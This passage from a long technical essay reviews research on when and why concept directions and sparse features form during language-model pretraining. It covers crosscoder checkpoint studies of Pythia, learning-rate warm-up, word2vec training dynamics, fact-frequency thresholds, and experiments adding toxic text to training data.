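Ge and colleagues also report that these features' directions before step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular to their directions afterward. The features may have rotated suddenly, or they may not have formed by then. Emergent features barely exist before step 1,000, so noise largely determines where their very short decoder vectors point, as it did at checkpoint A, and random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular. After step 1,000 the directions rotate slowly and clearly resemble their final form, as the early persona vectors did.

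Ge and colleagues found the same turn at about the same point in training in two Pythia-160M models with other random seeds, in a GPT-2 model, and when they used a different set of texts or half as many checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports a similar pattern for other measures, which start to move away from the random baseline around step 1,000 and level off around step 10,000 across many seeds and model sizes.

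More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between this rating and the training step at which the feature peaked was 0.309, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

The order is clearer for a few well-known types of feature in the 6.9B model. Features that respond to the previous token, whatever the current one is, arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. *Induction features*, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. So did features that stay active throughout one specific kind of context. Features for emotions that depend on a whole situation might resemble this last type, though nobody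 has tested that.

### Word frequencies first

The training loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. To find out what the model was learning instead, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with how often each token occurs and how often each token follows any given token. The predictions quickly came to match both sets of frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from such frequencies alone.

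Based on this, they propose that pretraining has two phases. In the *statistical learning phase*, the model learns the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. In the *feature learning phase*, it forms sparse features that reduce the loss further.

A measure of how features share the space supports the second half of the account. For a feature with decoder vector $d_i$, whose direction is $\hat d_i$, they compute

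$$\text{dimensionality}_i = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2} .$$

A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1, and two features with identical vectors score ½ each because they share one dimension. The total score over all features fell and then rose around the turn, and in Pythia-160M it ended at about 70% of the number of available dimensions. Ge and colleagues think training compresses the initialisation features, making room for the emergent ones.

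The first half of the account is less well supported, because it relies on the model's predictions, which can lag behind its activations. He et al. gave Pythia-6.9B prompts such as *The keys to the cabinet* and trained a probe to predict from the last activation whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 512 the probe was almost always right, while the model's choice between *is* and *are* was no better than chance. Probes given only the words of the prompt also stayed near chance.

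He et al. trace such gaps to the output table, which the model is still learning at this stage. So a model can appear to have learned only word pairs when its activations already contain some grammar. This agrees with Wang et al.'s finding that the loss was sensitive to grammatical directions from about step 64.

The two-phase account still bears on the first of the three rival answers, that word statistics alone produce a direction for anger. By step 1,000, Pythia has largely learned how often tokens and token pairs occur, but most middle-layer features form after that. If the anger direction is like most of these features, pair frequencies are not enough to produce it. Ge and colleagues did not measure looser statistics, such as which words appear in the same paragraph, so these could still contribute.

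### Which features a grammatical choice depends on

A decoder norm shows only that a feature is present. To find out which features affect behaviour, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as *The teachers near the desk are*, where the verb has to agree with *teachers* rather than *desk*. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for the right verb by multiplying two quantities: how much the feature's strength differs between the correct and altered versions of the task, and how sensitive the preference is to that strength.

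In Pythia-160M, two features for plural nouns appeared first, one of which responded mainly to plural subjects. Features for phrases like *near the desk* appeared later, including two that responded to the end of the phrase, where the verb comes next. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so the model kept changing how it solved the task. Removing a few tens of features ruined the model's performance, and keeping only those features restored it.

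The same method worked less well when the model had to complete *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to* with *Mary*. Removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it to its original level.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, built a measure of timing from such contributions. For each sentence, they take the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right verb. A feature's *indirect effect* is how much this difference rises when the feature is removed, which they estimate from gradients. They do this at each checkpoint, ignore the sign, and divide by the total:

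$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|} .$$

If removing a feature raised the difference by 0.2 at the first checkpoint, 0.2 at the second and 0.6 at the third, its *relative indirect effect* (RelIE) would be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. These are some of the real values for Pythia-1B:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
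| The word piece *-ans*, as in *vans* | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece *man* | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as *performance* | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last row means that 99% of the preposition feature's measured effect on verb agreement occurs at the end of training. RelIE gives only shares, so this feature could still have a smaller effect than others at that checkpoint.

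The table also shows that the model generally relies on detectors for particular words and word endings early in training, and more on grammatical categories later. Bayazit and colleagues found the same trend in OLMo-1B over a longer period, with features for groups such as plural nouns for occupations still appearing as training continued to 3 trillion tokens. In the multilingual model BLOOM, some single-language features were replaced by features shared across several languages, including one for *boss*, *chef* and *jefe*.

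Pythia-1B's accuracy on these sentences rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 64 and 2,000). This range includes the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. Accuracy then levelled off, but the features behind it kept changing, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed most of their move towards grammatical categories.

RelIE predicted the effects of removing features better than decoder norms did. In Pythia, the correlation with those effects averaged 0.945 for RelIE and 0.787 for a relative version of the decoder norm. For one kind of sentence, the norm's correlation fell to 0.316 when Bayazit and colleagues compared 128 million with 1 billion tokens. The comparison favours RelIE somewhat, because they had selected the features by their estimated effects. But it suggests that norms are a poor guide in the period when most features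 form.

Some of these histories may also be artefacts of the L1 penalty that Bayazit and colleagues used. For example, the feature for *man* contributes at 1 billion tokens, hardly at all at 4 billion, and again at the end. The model may have stopped relying on it for a time, or the crosscoder may have rebuilt the same information from other features at the middle checkpoint, as Minder and colleagues saw in Gemma.

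### About fifty features that persist

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used separate sparse autoencoders instead of a crosscoder, training one for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by comparing when the features were active across 20,000 tokens, and accepted a match if the correlation was at least 0.5.

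A *persistent carrier* here is a feature that is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 carriers and the larger one had 49, out of several thousand active features. By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger one had appeared.

The definition favours early features. The six checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, so a feature that forms after step 40,000 can't qualify. A feature present at all six checkpoints must have formed by step 1,000, because that is the first checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues nevertheless report that counting only these features strengthens the result, since 100% of them had formed by step 1,000.

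They also report that features form, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Part of this difference comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. The first interval is 1,000 steps long and the other five average 28,400, so the rate per step would look 28 times higher in the first interval even if every interval contained the same number of changes. There was also a real decline in Pythia-160M, where their count of new feature activity was about eight times higher in the first interval than in the second, which was nine times as long.

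### What the removal experiment shows

Stecher and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on the carriers by removing all of them at once, in all four layers, and measuring the rise in the loss. They compared this with removing two other groups of about the same size. *Non-persistent roots* are broad features from the same layers that were stable in fewer than four checkpoints. *Leaves* are features whose activity does not contain that of any other feature, matched by layer and by how often they are active. These are the rises in the loss, with 95% intervals:

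| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the carriers clearly matter more than either control group. In the smaller model, the intervals for carriers and roots overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't show that persistence makes a difference there. The control results also differ between models, with leaves having no effect in one and a larger effect than roots in the other.

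The researchers matched the roots to the carriers by layer, number and breadth category, but not by how often they were active, which is a possible confound. If carriers are active on more tokens, removing them changes more of the model's predictions, whether or not they formed early. The paper also describes the removal inconsistently, as setting the features to zero in one place and as replacing them with their average in another. For a feature that is nearly always on, setting it to zero does more damage than replacing it with its average.

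Another result limits what we can learn about concepts from the carriers. In Pythia-160M, nearly all the damage came from removing 19 carriers that either respond to things like encoding errors and fragments of Chinese characters or have no clear interpretation. Removing only those 19 raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32, which respond to recognisable word forms and discourse markers, raised it by 0.001.

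Stecher and colleagues could partly predict at step 1,000 which features would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other feature, their predictor ranked the carrier higher 80% of the time in the smaller model and 83% in the larger. This is well above chance, but carriers are so rare that the predictor would be of little use for finding them. Only four of its top 37 choices in the smaller model were right. The best clue was how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens.

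At that stage the carriers were already active on much the same tokens as at the end, but their directions were almost entirely unlike the final ones. Stecher and colleagues conclude that function settles before direction and suggest that early training selects features for what they respond to. However, some of this contrast comes from their method. They matched features by the tokens they were active on, so a feature could not count as stable if those tokens changed too much, but its direction could change by any amount.

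If training rotated the whole activation space, directions would also change while activity stayed the same. Maruyama and Pace saw signs of such a general reorganisation in OLMo 3. The dictionaries also add some noise, since Stecher and colleagues trained each one on at most about 256,000 tokens, compared with 800 million for Ge and colleagues' crosscoders. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other seeds and a larger training budget, the number of carriers changed by no more than 12% across seeds, and the gap between carriers and roots in the larger model reappeared every time.

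### Learning or warm-up

The turn near step 1,000 comes late in Pythia's *warm-up*, the early part of training when the learning rate rises steadily from near zero to its maximum. Warm-up prevents large, unstable changes to the random weights, and in Pythia it ends at step 1,430. Features might form around step 1,000 because the model has finished learning simple frequencies, or because the learning rate has only then become high enough. The reruns with other seeds can't separate these explanations because they use the same warm-up.

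The most direct evidence comes from He and colleagues, who followed the output table through training in three Pythia models and found that it reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. They then trained models with 31 million parameters and found that halving the warm-up from 1,430 to 715 steps didn't change the timing of the output table's features. Raising the learning rate of the output table alone made the features peak earlier. The median feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate.

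This test was probably too coarse to rule out warm-up. Suppose a feature peaks once the learning rates of all steps so far add up to a certain total. During warm-up the rate grows in proportion to the step $t$, so the total grows as $t^2$. Quadrupling the rate should then halve the time to the peak, as He and colleagues observed. Halving the warm-up only doubles the rate at each early step, so it should divide the time by $\sqrt2$ and move the peak from step 64 to about step 45. The nearest checkpoints are at steps 32 and 64, so the shift could easily go unnoticed. Each condition also had only one training run, and the output table may not develop on the same schedule as middle-layer features.

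A better test may already be possible. He and colleagues trained a fifth small model with a warm-up of 5,720 steps, but left it out of their comparison because training stopped before the learning rate reached its maximum. Its checkpoints are public. If the total learning rate determines when features form, they should form about twice as late in this model, and the checkpoints could show that delay. Researchers could also run a crosscoder on the model's activations to see whether features begin to form at the same step as in the normal model or at the same training loss. The same loss would support the two-phase account, because it would mean that features form once the model has little more to gain from learning simple frequencies, whatever the schedule.

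Learning and warm-up can both be part of the explanation. Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rises from chance to over 90% in this period, which shows that the model is learning something. Warm-up may determine when this happens without determining what the model learns first. Step 1,000 therefore reflects Pythia's training schedule as much as it reflects language, and we shouldn't expect features to form after 2 billion tokens in every model.

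### Whether a crosscoder can merge unlike features

A crosscoder gives a feature the same strength on a given token at every checkpoint, so it might merge an early feature with an unrelated later one. Ge and colleagues argue that the crosscoder's training discourages this. If one feature is active on dates and the other on plural nouns, the merged feature is active on both, and every checkpoint's decoder adds something wrong on half of those tokens. The merged feature would also look incoherent to a reader, and Ge and colleagues report that their features were generally coherent.

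The argument is convincing for features that have little in common, but less so for features that overlap. Suppose a model has a feature for words like *furious* and *livid* early in training, and later has one for anger in general. If those words make up 90% of the tokens that activate the later feature, a single merged feature would reconstruct the early activations with only a small error and free a place in the dictionary. The merged feature's early decoder norm would be about 90% of the word feature's strength. A researcher who read the passages where the merged feature was most active would see what looked like a general anger feature that had existed from the start.

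Shared strengths make this mistake easier because the encoder can recognise anger from late checkpoints, while the early decoder only needs activations that vary with the feature's strength. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in crosscoders that cover several layers of one model. Decoder norms were spread evenly across the layers, but only one or two layers determined when a typical feature was active. Researchers comparing checkpoints could test for this mismatch by computing a feature's strength from the early checkpoints alone and seeing whether the feature is still active on the same passages.

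In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed that features exclusive to one of two models tend to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things. If the same happens with checkpoints, a feature that appears only late in training may be a mixture of unrelated concepts.

Crosscoders also have the opposite problem of splitting one concept into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features for long repeated passages in Pythia-160M, each present in a different period of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more features, although almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. Tracking only the last of the three would make the concept seem to form much later than it did.

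*ChronoLens* (2026) uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, and it includes a control that would also suit checkpoint studies. It trains a second, "null" crosscoder with the same data and settings, and accepts the real one only if it finds at least twice as many condition-specific features as the null one.

### No emotion features so far

None of the three checkpoint studies identifies a feature for an emotion. Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues selected features by their effect on grammar, repetition and similar tasks, and the carriers that Stecher and colleagues could interpret were mostly word forms and discourse markers. Their dictionaries may well contain features for anger or calm that nobody has looked for. So we know that most features in Pythia begin to form near step 1,000, but not whether features for emotions are among them. Persona vectors already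 worked after 13 billion tokens of OLMo 3's training, but Pythia doesn't reach that amount of text until about step 6,000, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

An existing method would be enough to look for emotion features. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) finds them in finished models by averaging each feature's strength over texts labelled with an emotion and keeping the features that are strongly and consistently active. It found an average of 251 per model, mainly in the middle and later layers, and these accounted for a substantial part of the model's tendency to name the right emotion.

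Researchers could run texts like Sofroniew and colleagues' stories, which don't name the emotion, through Ge and colleagues' crosscoders. They could then plot the decoder norms of the features they find and steer with those features at each checkpoint.

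## Why predicting the next word produces directions, and how much data it takes

Checkpoint studies can show when a direction forms, but not why it forms in a model that only learns to predict the next word. Part of the reason is the network's last step, which turns an activation into probabilities. It helps explain why the model doesn't store sadness as a different pattern in every situation, though in principle it could.

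### From odds to a direction

After the last layer, the model has an activation $h$ for the text so far, and its output table has a vector $w$ for each word. A word's score is the inner product $h \cdot w$, the same multiplication and addition that gave sentences their anger scores in the toy model. The model then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. This operation is the *softmax*. The total is the same for every word, so it cancels when we compare two words:

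$$\ln\frac{P(\text{wept})}{P(\text{laughed})} = h\cdot(w_{\text{wept}}-w_{\text{laughed}}).$$

The left side is the *log-odds* of *wept* over *laughed*. Suppose sadness multiplies these odds by 7.4, whatever else is going on in the text. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so for any plain context and its sad counterpart,

$$(h_{\text{sad}}-h_{\text{plain}})\cdot(w_{\text{wept}}-w_{\text{laughed}}) = 2 .$$

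In a model with two numbers per activation, let the vector for *wept* be (1, 2) and the vector for *laughed* be (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 2), so only the second coordinate of $h$ affects the odds of *wept* relative to *laughed*.

| Setting | Odds, plain | Odds, sad | Second coordinate, plain | Second coordinate, sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the station, she… | 0.5 | 3.7 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
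| At the office, he… | 0.05 | 0.37 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The odds at the station are ten times those at the office, but sadness shifts the second coordinate by 1 in both places.

This pair of words does not determine how much the first coordinate shifts. A second pair, *tears* and *smiles*, might have the difference (1, 1), and sadness might raise the log-odds of *tears* over *smiles* by 1.5. The first coordinate then has to shift by 0.5, so sadness adds (0.5, 1) to the activation in every context. This shift is a concept direction, and a difference of means would find it. A real activation has thousands of coordinates, but the vocabulary is usually larger still, so there can be enough pairs of words to determine the shift in every coordinate.

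The argument holds only if the model has learned the right odds, which it hasn't early in training. Sadness must also have the same effect on those odds in every context, which is not always true, since people also weep for joy at weddings. The argument applies only to the final activation (after a last rescaling step, in most models). Researchers usually extract emotion vectors from earlier layers, where a concept can be present without lining up with the output table, as Billa showed in work on capitals.

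### When the odds don't match

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for word vectors. In its model of language, each word stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not, male or female, and positive or negative sentiment. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, *The ruler of a kingdom is a* settles royalty but not gender, so the next word could be *king* or *queen*.

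Jiang and colleagues' theorem assumes that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of male over female do not depend on the other concepts. *King* minus *queen* is then parallel to *man* minus *woman*, at least within the space that those contexts span. The assumption holds if all concepts are independent, but they are not independent in real language, and Jiang and colleagues call the assumption restrictive.

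They found that directions form without it. They generated data with three to seven concepts that depended on each other in random ways, and trained small models to predict the missing concepts. The vectors for each concept still had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with each other.

Jiang and colleagues argue that contexts that determine a concept, such as whether a person is male or female, dominate training. After *the princess grew up to be a*, the probability of *king* should be almost zero. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of *king* and *queen* apart. Training on the same contexts also pushes *man* and *woman* apart in the same direction. They proved that in a simplified version of this task, gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting weights) eventually makes all these differences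 parallel. If the context vectors are trained at the same time, they also line up with the word vectors.

I doubt that this second mechanism contributes as much to directions for emotions. Few words become impossible in a sad context, since even a sad person can laugh, whereas a female ruler is never a king. They would then depend more on the first mechanism, which requires the effect on the odds to be similar across situations.

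What happens when the effect is only roughly similar? Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved this for a simple network without nonlinear steps that learns two yes-or-no concepts. They used shape and colour, but sadness and setting would work the same way. They measured $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between the direction for the first concept in one setting and its direction in the other. By the end of training,

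$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}} .$$

Here $\nu$ measures how strongly the data depend on the particular combination of concept and setting, relative to how strongly they depend on the concept alone. We write $\nu_x$ for the network's inputs and $\nu_y$ for its prediction targets. With $\nu_x = 0.5$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, the cosine similarity ends at 0.67. If either $\nu_x$ or $\nu_y$ is zero, the similarity ends at 1. Clean labels can make $\nu_y$ zero, but Yang and colleagues point out that it can be considerably larger in next-word prediction, where the target is one of many words that could have followed.

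The similarity can also peak before training ends. If $\nu_x\nu_y$ is below 1 and the similarity starts below its final value, it rises above that value and then falls back, and smaller initial weights produce a higher peak. Yang and colleagues also saw a rise and fall in an image-recognition network. If language models behave this way, a sadness direction found in one setting could work better in other settings halfway through training than at the end. A researcher who uses resemblance to the final direction to determine when the sadness direction formed would miss this.

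### Strong patterns form first

None of these results shows how long a direction takes to form. The best theory of that is for word2vec, a much simpler program from 2013 that learns one vector for each word based on the words that occur near it. It is a two-layer linear network that ignores word order. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) found an exact solution for the training dynamics of a close approximation of word2vec.

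Their starting point is a table with an entry for every pair of words,

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would by chance. Training adjusts the word vectors until their inner products match this table as closely as possible. The table breaks down into independent patterns (its eigenvectors), each with a strength $\lambda$, and training learns them separately. A pattern that starts at size $s^2$ takes a time of about

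$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}.$$

A simple example has a vocabulary of four words: *joyful*, *proud*, *angry* and *afraid*. The table has 1 for a word with itself, 0.6 for two words of the same valence and −0.6 for two of opposite valence. The pattern that separates pleasant from unpleasant words then has a strength of 2.8, and the pattern that separates *angry* from *afraid* has a strength of 0.4. If both start at 0.001, the model learns the first in 2.8 units of time and the second in 15, so it learns that anger is unpleasant long before it can tell anger from fear.

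In training on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the first patterns to form corresponded to biography, government and geography. The simplified model solved 65% of a standard set of word analogies, only slightly below word2vec's 68%. A narrower concept, such as the difference between *went* and *going*, depended on a few strong patterns. Its direction became clearer as these formed, then noisier as weaker, mostly irrelevant ones followed, so this direction, too, was clearest before training ended.

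The order in which components form also depends on the training objective. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a simplified next-word predictor and also finds that concepts correspond to the main components of the data's statistics. But under one reweighting of the loss, all the components formed at the same time. The four-word example is therefore a reason to expect models to learn valence before finer distinctions, and it fits the valence Hollowell found in embedding tables, but a real model might not learn them in that order.

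### How often a fact has to occur

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tried to find how many examples a model needs to form a direction. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in two OLMo models and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters.

A relation of this kind needs more than one direction, because it connects many countries to many capitals. The researchers tested whether a single linear formula could do the job. If $s$ is the activation for *France* and $o$ is the activation from which the model predicts *Paris*, the formula is

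$$o \approx Ws + b ,$$

with the same $W$ and $b$ for every country. They estimated $W$ and $b$ from a few examples and then ran the formula backwards. To turn *Paris* into *London*, they computed what change in the activation for *France* should produce that answer, made the change, and checked the model's output. The share of successful edits is the relation's *causality* score, and they treated a score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

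They also counted how often the two terms of each fact occurred together. For the OLMo models, they could reconstruct the training data in the order the models received it, so they searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms and recorded each time two of them appeared in the same training sequence. This gave them a count for each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to the end of training.

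The causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together, and more weakly with how often each occurred by itself. Relations became consistently linear once their pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Some relations were linear below these thresholds.

In the OLMo models, the timing of the occurrences didn't matter. A common relation could be linear at the first checkpoint, while a rare one could still fail to be linear at the last. Within one relation, the number of occurrences and the amount of training always rise together, so comparing different relations helps show which is responsible.

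The threshold of 1,000 occurrences can be used to calculate when in training a direction forms. In OLMo-7B, a pair that occurs 100 times per billion tokens reaches the threshold after 10 billion tokens, before the first checkpoint Merullo and colleagues tested. A pair that occurs once every 2 billion tokens reaches it after 2 trillion, at the very end of training.

I wouldn't read much into the differences between the three models. Merullo and colleagues suggest that OLMo-1B may need more examples because it is smaller. But GPT-J was trained on different data, and its counts are slightly higher because they come from whole documents instead of training sequences.

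### Estimating the data from the model

If the frequency of facts in the training data affects a model's representations, researchers might be able to use those representations to estimate frequencies in data that a developer has not released. Merullo and colleagues tried this with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were scores for how well the linear formula worked, the language model's accuracy, and the probability the language model gave to the right answer. They tested the random forest on relations it had not trained on, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true frequency.

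It predicted the frequency of single terms, such as *Paris*, correctly about 70% of the time. It also worked across models to some extent. When fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 42% without the linearity scores and 31% for always guessing the average.

Some estimates were still far off. The constellation Boötes occurs 2,817 times, but the estimate was 974,550. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's mother.

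Estimates of how often two terms occur *together* were hardly better than guessing the average, and in one test they were no better. This is a little surprising, since that count was most closely related to linearity. The counts for pairs cluster tightly around their average, so guessing the average is hard to improve on.

### Is frequency the cause?

A correlation of 0.82 doesn't show that more examples make a relation linear. People write most about well-known facts, which may also be easier to learn for other reasons. Linearity also had a correlation of 0.74 with the model's accuracy after five worked examples, so the count could partly reflect how well the model has learned the relation.

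A model can answer correctly without a linear relation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked, and these pairs had occurred together just 21 times on average. A relation can also become linear before the answers are reliable. At one point in training, 65% of edits to the relation between foods and their countries worked, but accuracy was only 42%. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require training models on altered data.

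Researchers have done this with word embeddings, and the result complicates the idea of a threshold. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied the months, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. The circle remained after they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together and trained the embeddings again. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, similarly found that the word pairs that exemplify a relation are not the main reason for the relation's regular structure.

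Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why deleting the pairs has so little effect. They describe each word by a list of attributes, each of which multiplies the chance that it occurs with another word by its own factor. In the simplest version, two words that agree on an attribute might occur together 1.5 times as often as they would without its effect, and two that disagree half as often. *Furious*, which agrees with *shouted* on anger, would then occur with it three times as often as an otherwise identical calm word would. The same factor of 3 applies to every angry word and its calm counterpart, so the attribute again has a constant effect on the odds. Thousands of words carry information about the attribute, so removing a few pairs hardly changes the pattern.

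Months occur with words for weather, holidays and harvests, and a model can learn the order of the months from these words alone. Similarly, it can learn that *furious* and *livid* are related even if they never appear in the same sentence.

Capitals are different, because a model can hardly learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia without text that connects the two. But even here, the number of times the two names occur together may partly reflect how often each occurs with other relevant words. A threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences would then roughly measure total exposure, not how many co-occurrences the model needs.

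### Adding toxic text to the training data

The closest experiment to one on emotions is about toxicity, which also has no single word as its answer. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with a tiny transformer whose residual stream had only four dimensions. It had to represent twelve features, so their directions could not all be perpendicular. The researchers measured each feature's *entanglement*, its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. When one group of features had little training data, it was more entangled than the others. As the researchers added data for that group, its entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

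They then trained OLMo-1B models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, the same amount for each model, and added text from the forum 4chan in proportions from 0 to 25%. Toxicity probes were on average 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points more accurate in the model with the most 4chan text than in the model with none. More attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) also had very accurate probes, which matters more for steering than average accuracy does. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the model with 4chan text and about 6 in the model without.

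Without steering, models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text. When steered away from toxic text, they produced less of it than models trained on clean data, but only up to a certain share of 4chan text in the training data.

This is causal evidence that training data affect how clearly a model represents a concept. But the effect on the average probe is small, and it is probably more uncertain than the interval implies, because the test seems to have treated attention heads as separate observations and there were only two training runs for each mixture. The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall. The model without any 4chan text still had a toxicity direction, so the experiment doesn't show how little data it takes to form one. Li and colleagues tested only finished models, so we also don't know whether the extra data made the direction form earlier.

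*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that, under certain conditions, removing a gender direction from trained word embeddings is equivalent to training them on a corpus without gender bias.

### Common and rare emotions

The threshold of 1,000 is hard to apply to emotions because there is no obvious thing to count. The word *France* makes *Paris* much more likely, but grief slightly changes the odds of hundreds of words, and many passages about grief never name it.

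By a very rough calculation, an emotion has to occur only about once every 4 million tokens to reach 1,000 occurrences by OLMo 3's first tested checkpoint, at 4.2 billion tokens. It has to occur only once every 410 million tokens to do so by the first CrystalCoder checkpoint that She and colleagues probably tested, at about 410 billion tokens. Anger, sadness and disgust are surely much more common than that. If a threshold similar to the one for facts applied to emotions, all six of their emotion directions would have formed before their first measurement. Rarity is therefore a poor explanation for why anger became steerable so late in CrystalCoder, or why sadness took longer than anger.

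How strongly an emotion affects the next word may matter more than how often it occurs. Suppose we compare sad and plain passages to see whether sadness changes the odds between two words that are otherwise about equally likely. If sadness shifts the log-odds by 2, as in the example with *wept* and *laughed*, we need about 10 occurrences in each group for the shift to be twice its standard error. If it shifts them by 0.1, we need about 3,200, because the number grows with the inverse square of the effect. A model learns from many words at once and doesn't run statistical tests, so these numbers are not estimates of when a direction forms. But by the same reasoning, the direction for an emotion that strongly affects word choice, such as rage, could form early even if the emotion is uncommon, and the direction for a common but subtle one, such as mild contentment, could take longer.

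Text about common emotions can also help a model learn rare ones. A model trained on little text about spite could still place it near anger, because the two share much of their vocabulary and many of their situations. Together with the results on word2vec, this predicts that a model learns valence first, then broad families such as anger and fear, then distinctions within a family, such as between spite and resentment. It also predicts that when a direction for a rare emotion forms depends heavily on what the emotion is compared with. A direction that separates spiteful from neutral text could form almost as early as one for anger, while a direction that separates spite from anger would form much later.

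Nobody appears to have tested any of this. Merullo et al. left non-factual relations to future work. She et al. found that onsets varied between concepts but didn't compare them with the training data.

Merullo and colleagues have released their counting code, and the OLMo training data are public. But counting the word *spiteful* would miss most spiteful behaviour, so researchers would need to run an emotion classifier over a sample of the training text. They could then compare the frequency of each of the 171 emotions with its onset, measured once against neutral text and once against the most similar emotion. To find out whether frequency is the cause, they would have to train small models on text with less of one emotion, much as Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text. Removing only the sentences that name the emotion would probably change little, just as the months stayed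 arranged in a circle. They would also need to remove passages that show the emotion indirectly, such as descriptions of slammed doors and unanswered letters.

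## A truth direction grown in small models

Researchers can test what makes a direction form by writing the training data themselves, changing one thing in it, and training again. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) did this for a truth direction in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Their models train in half an hour or less, so they could try many versions of the data and work out how the weights produce the direction.

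### Texts of four tokens

Each training text consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. If the attributes were capitals, one text might be *France Paris Japan Tokyo*. Every subject has one correct attribute. The program that generates the data first sets whether a text will be true or false. In a true text both attributes are correct, and in a false one the program picks both at random, as in *France Lima Japan Oslo*. The main experiment used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true texts.

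A text counts as true here if its attribute is the one that usually follows its subject. The model gets no labels for which texts are true, and no single word marks a text as false. *Paris* is correct after *France* and wrong after *Japan*, so the model has to compare the attribute with the subject.

Ravfogel and colleagues chose this design because they think that false statements cluster in real text too. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. As evidence, they used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were marked as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weaker support than it looks, because such labels normally mark events that the article itself says did not happen.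 The sentence *the minister did not resign* contains a "false" event but may be true.

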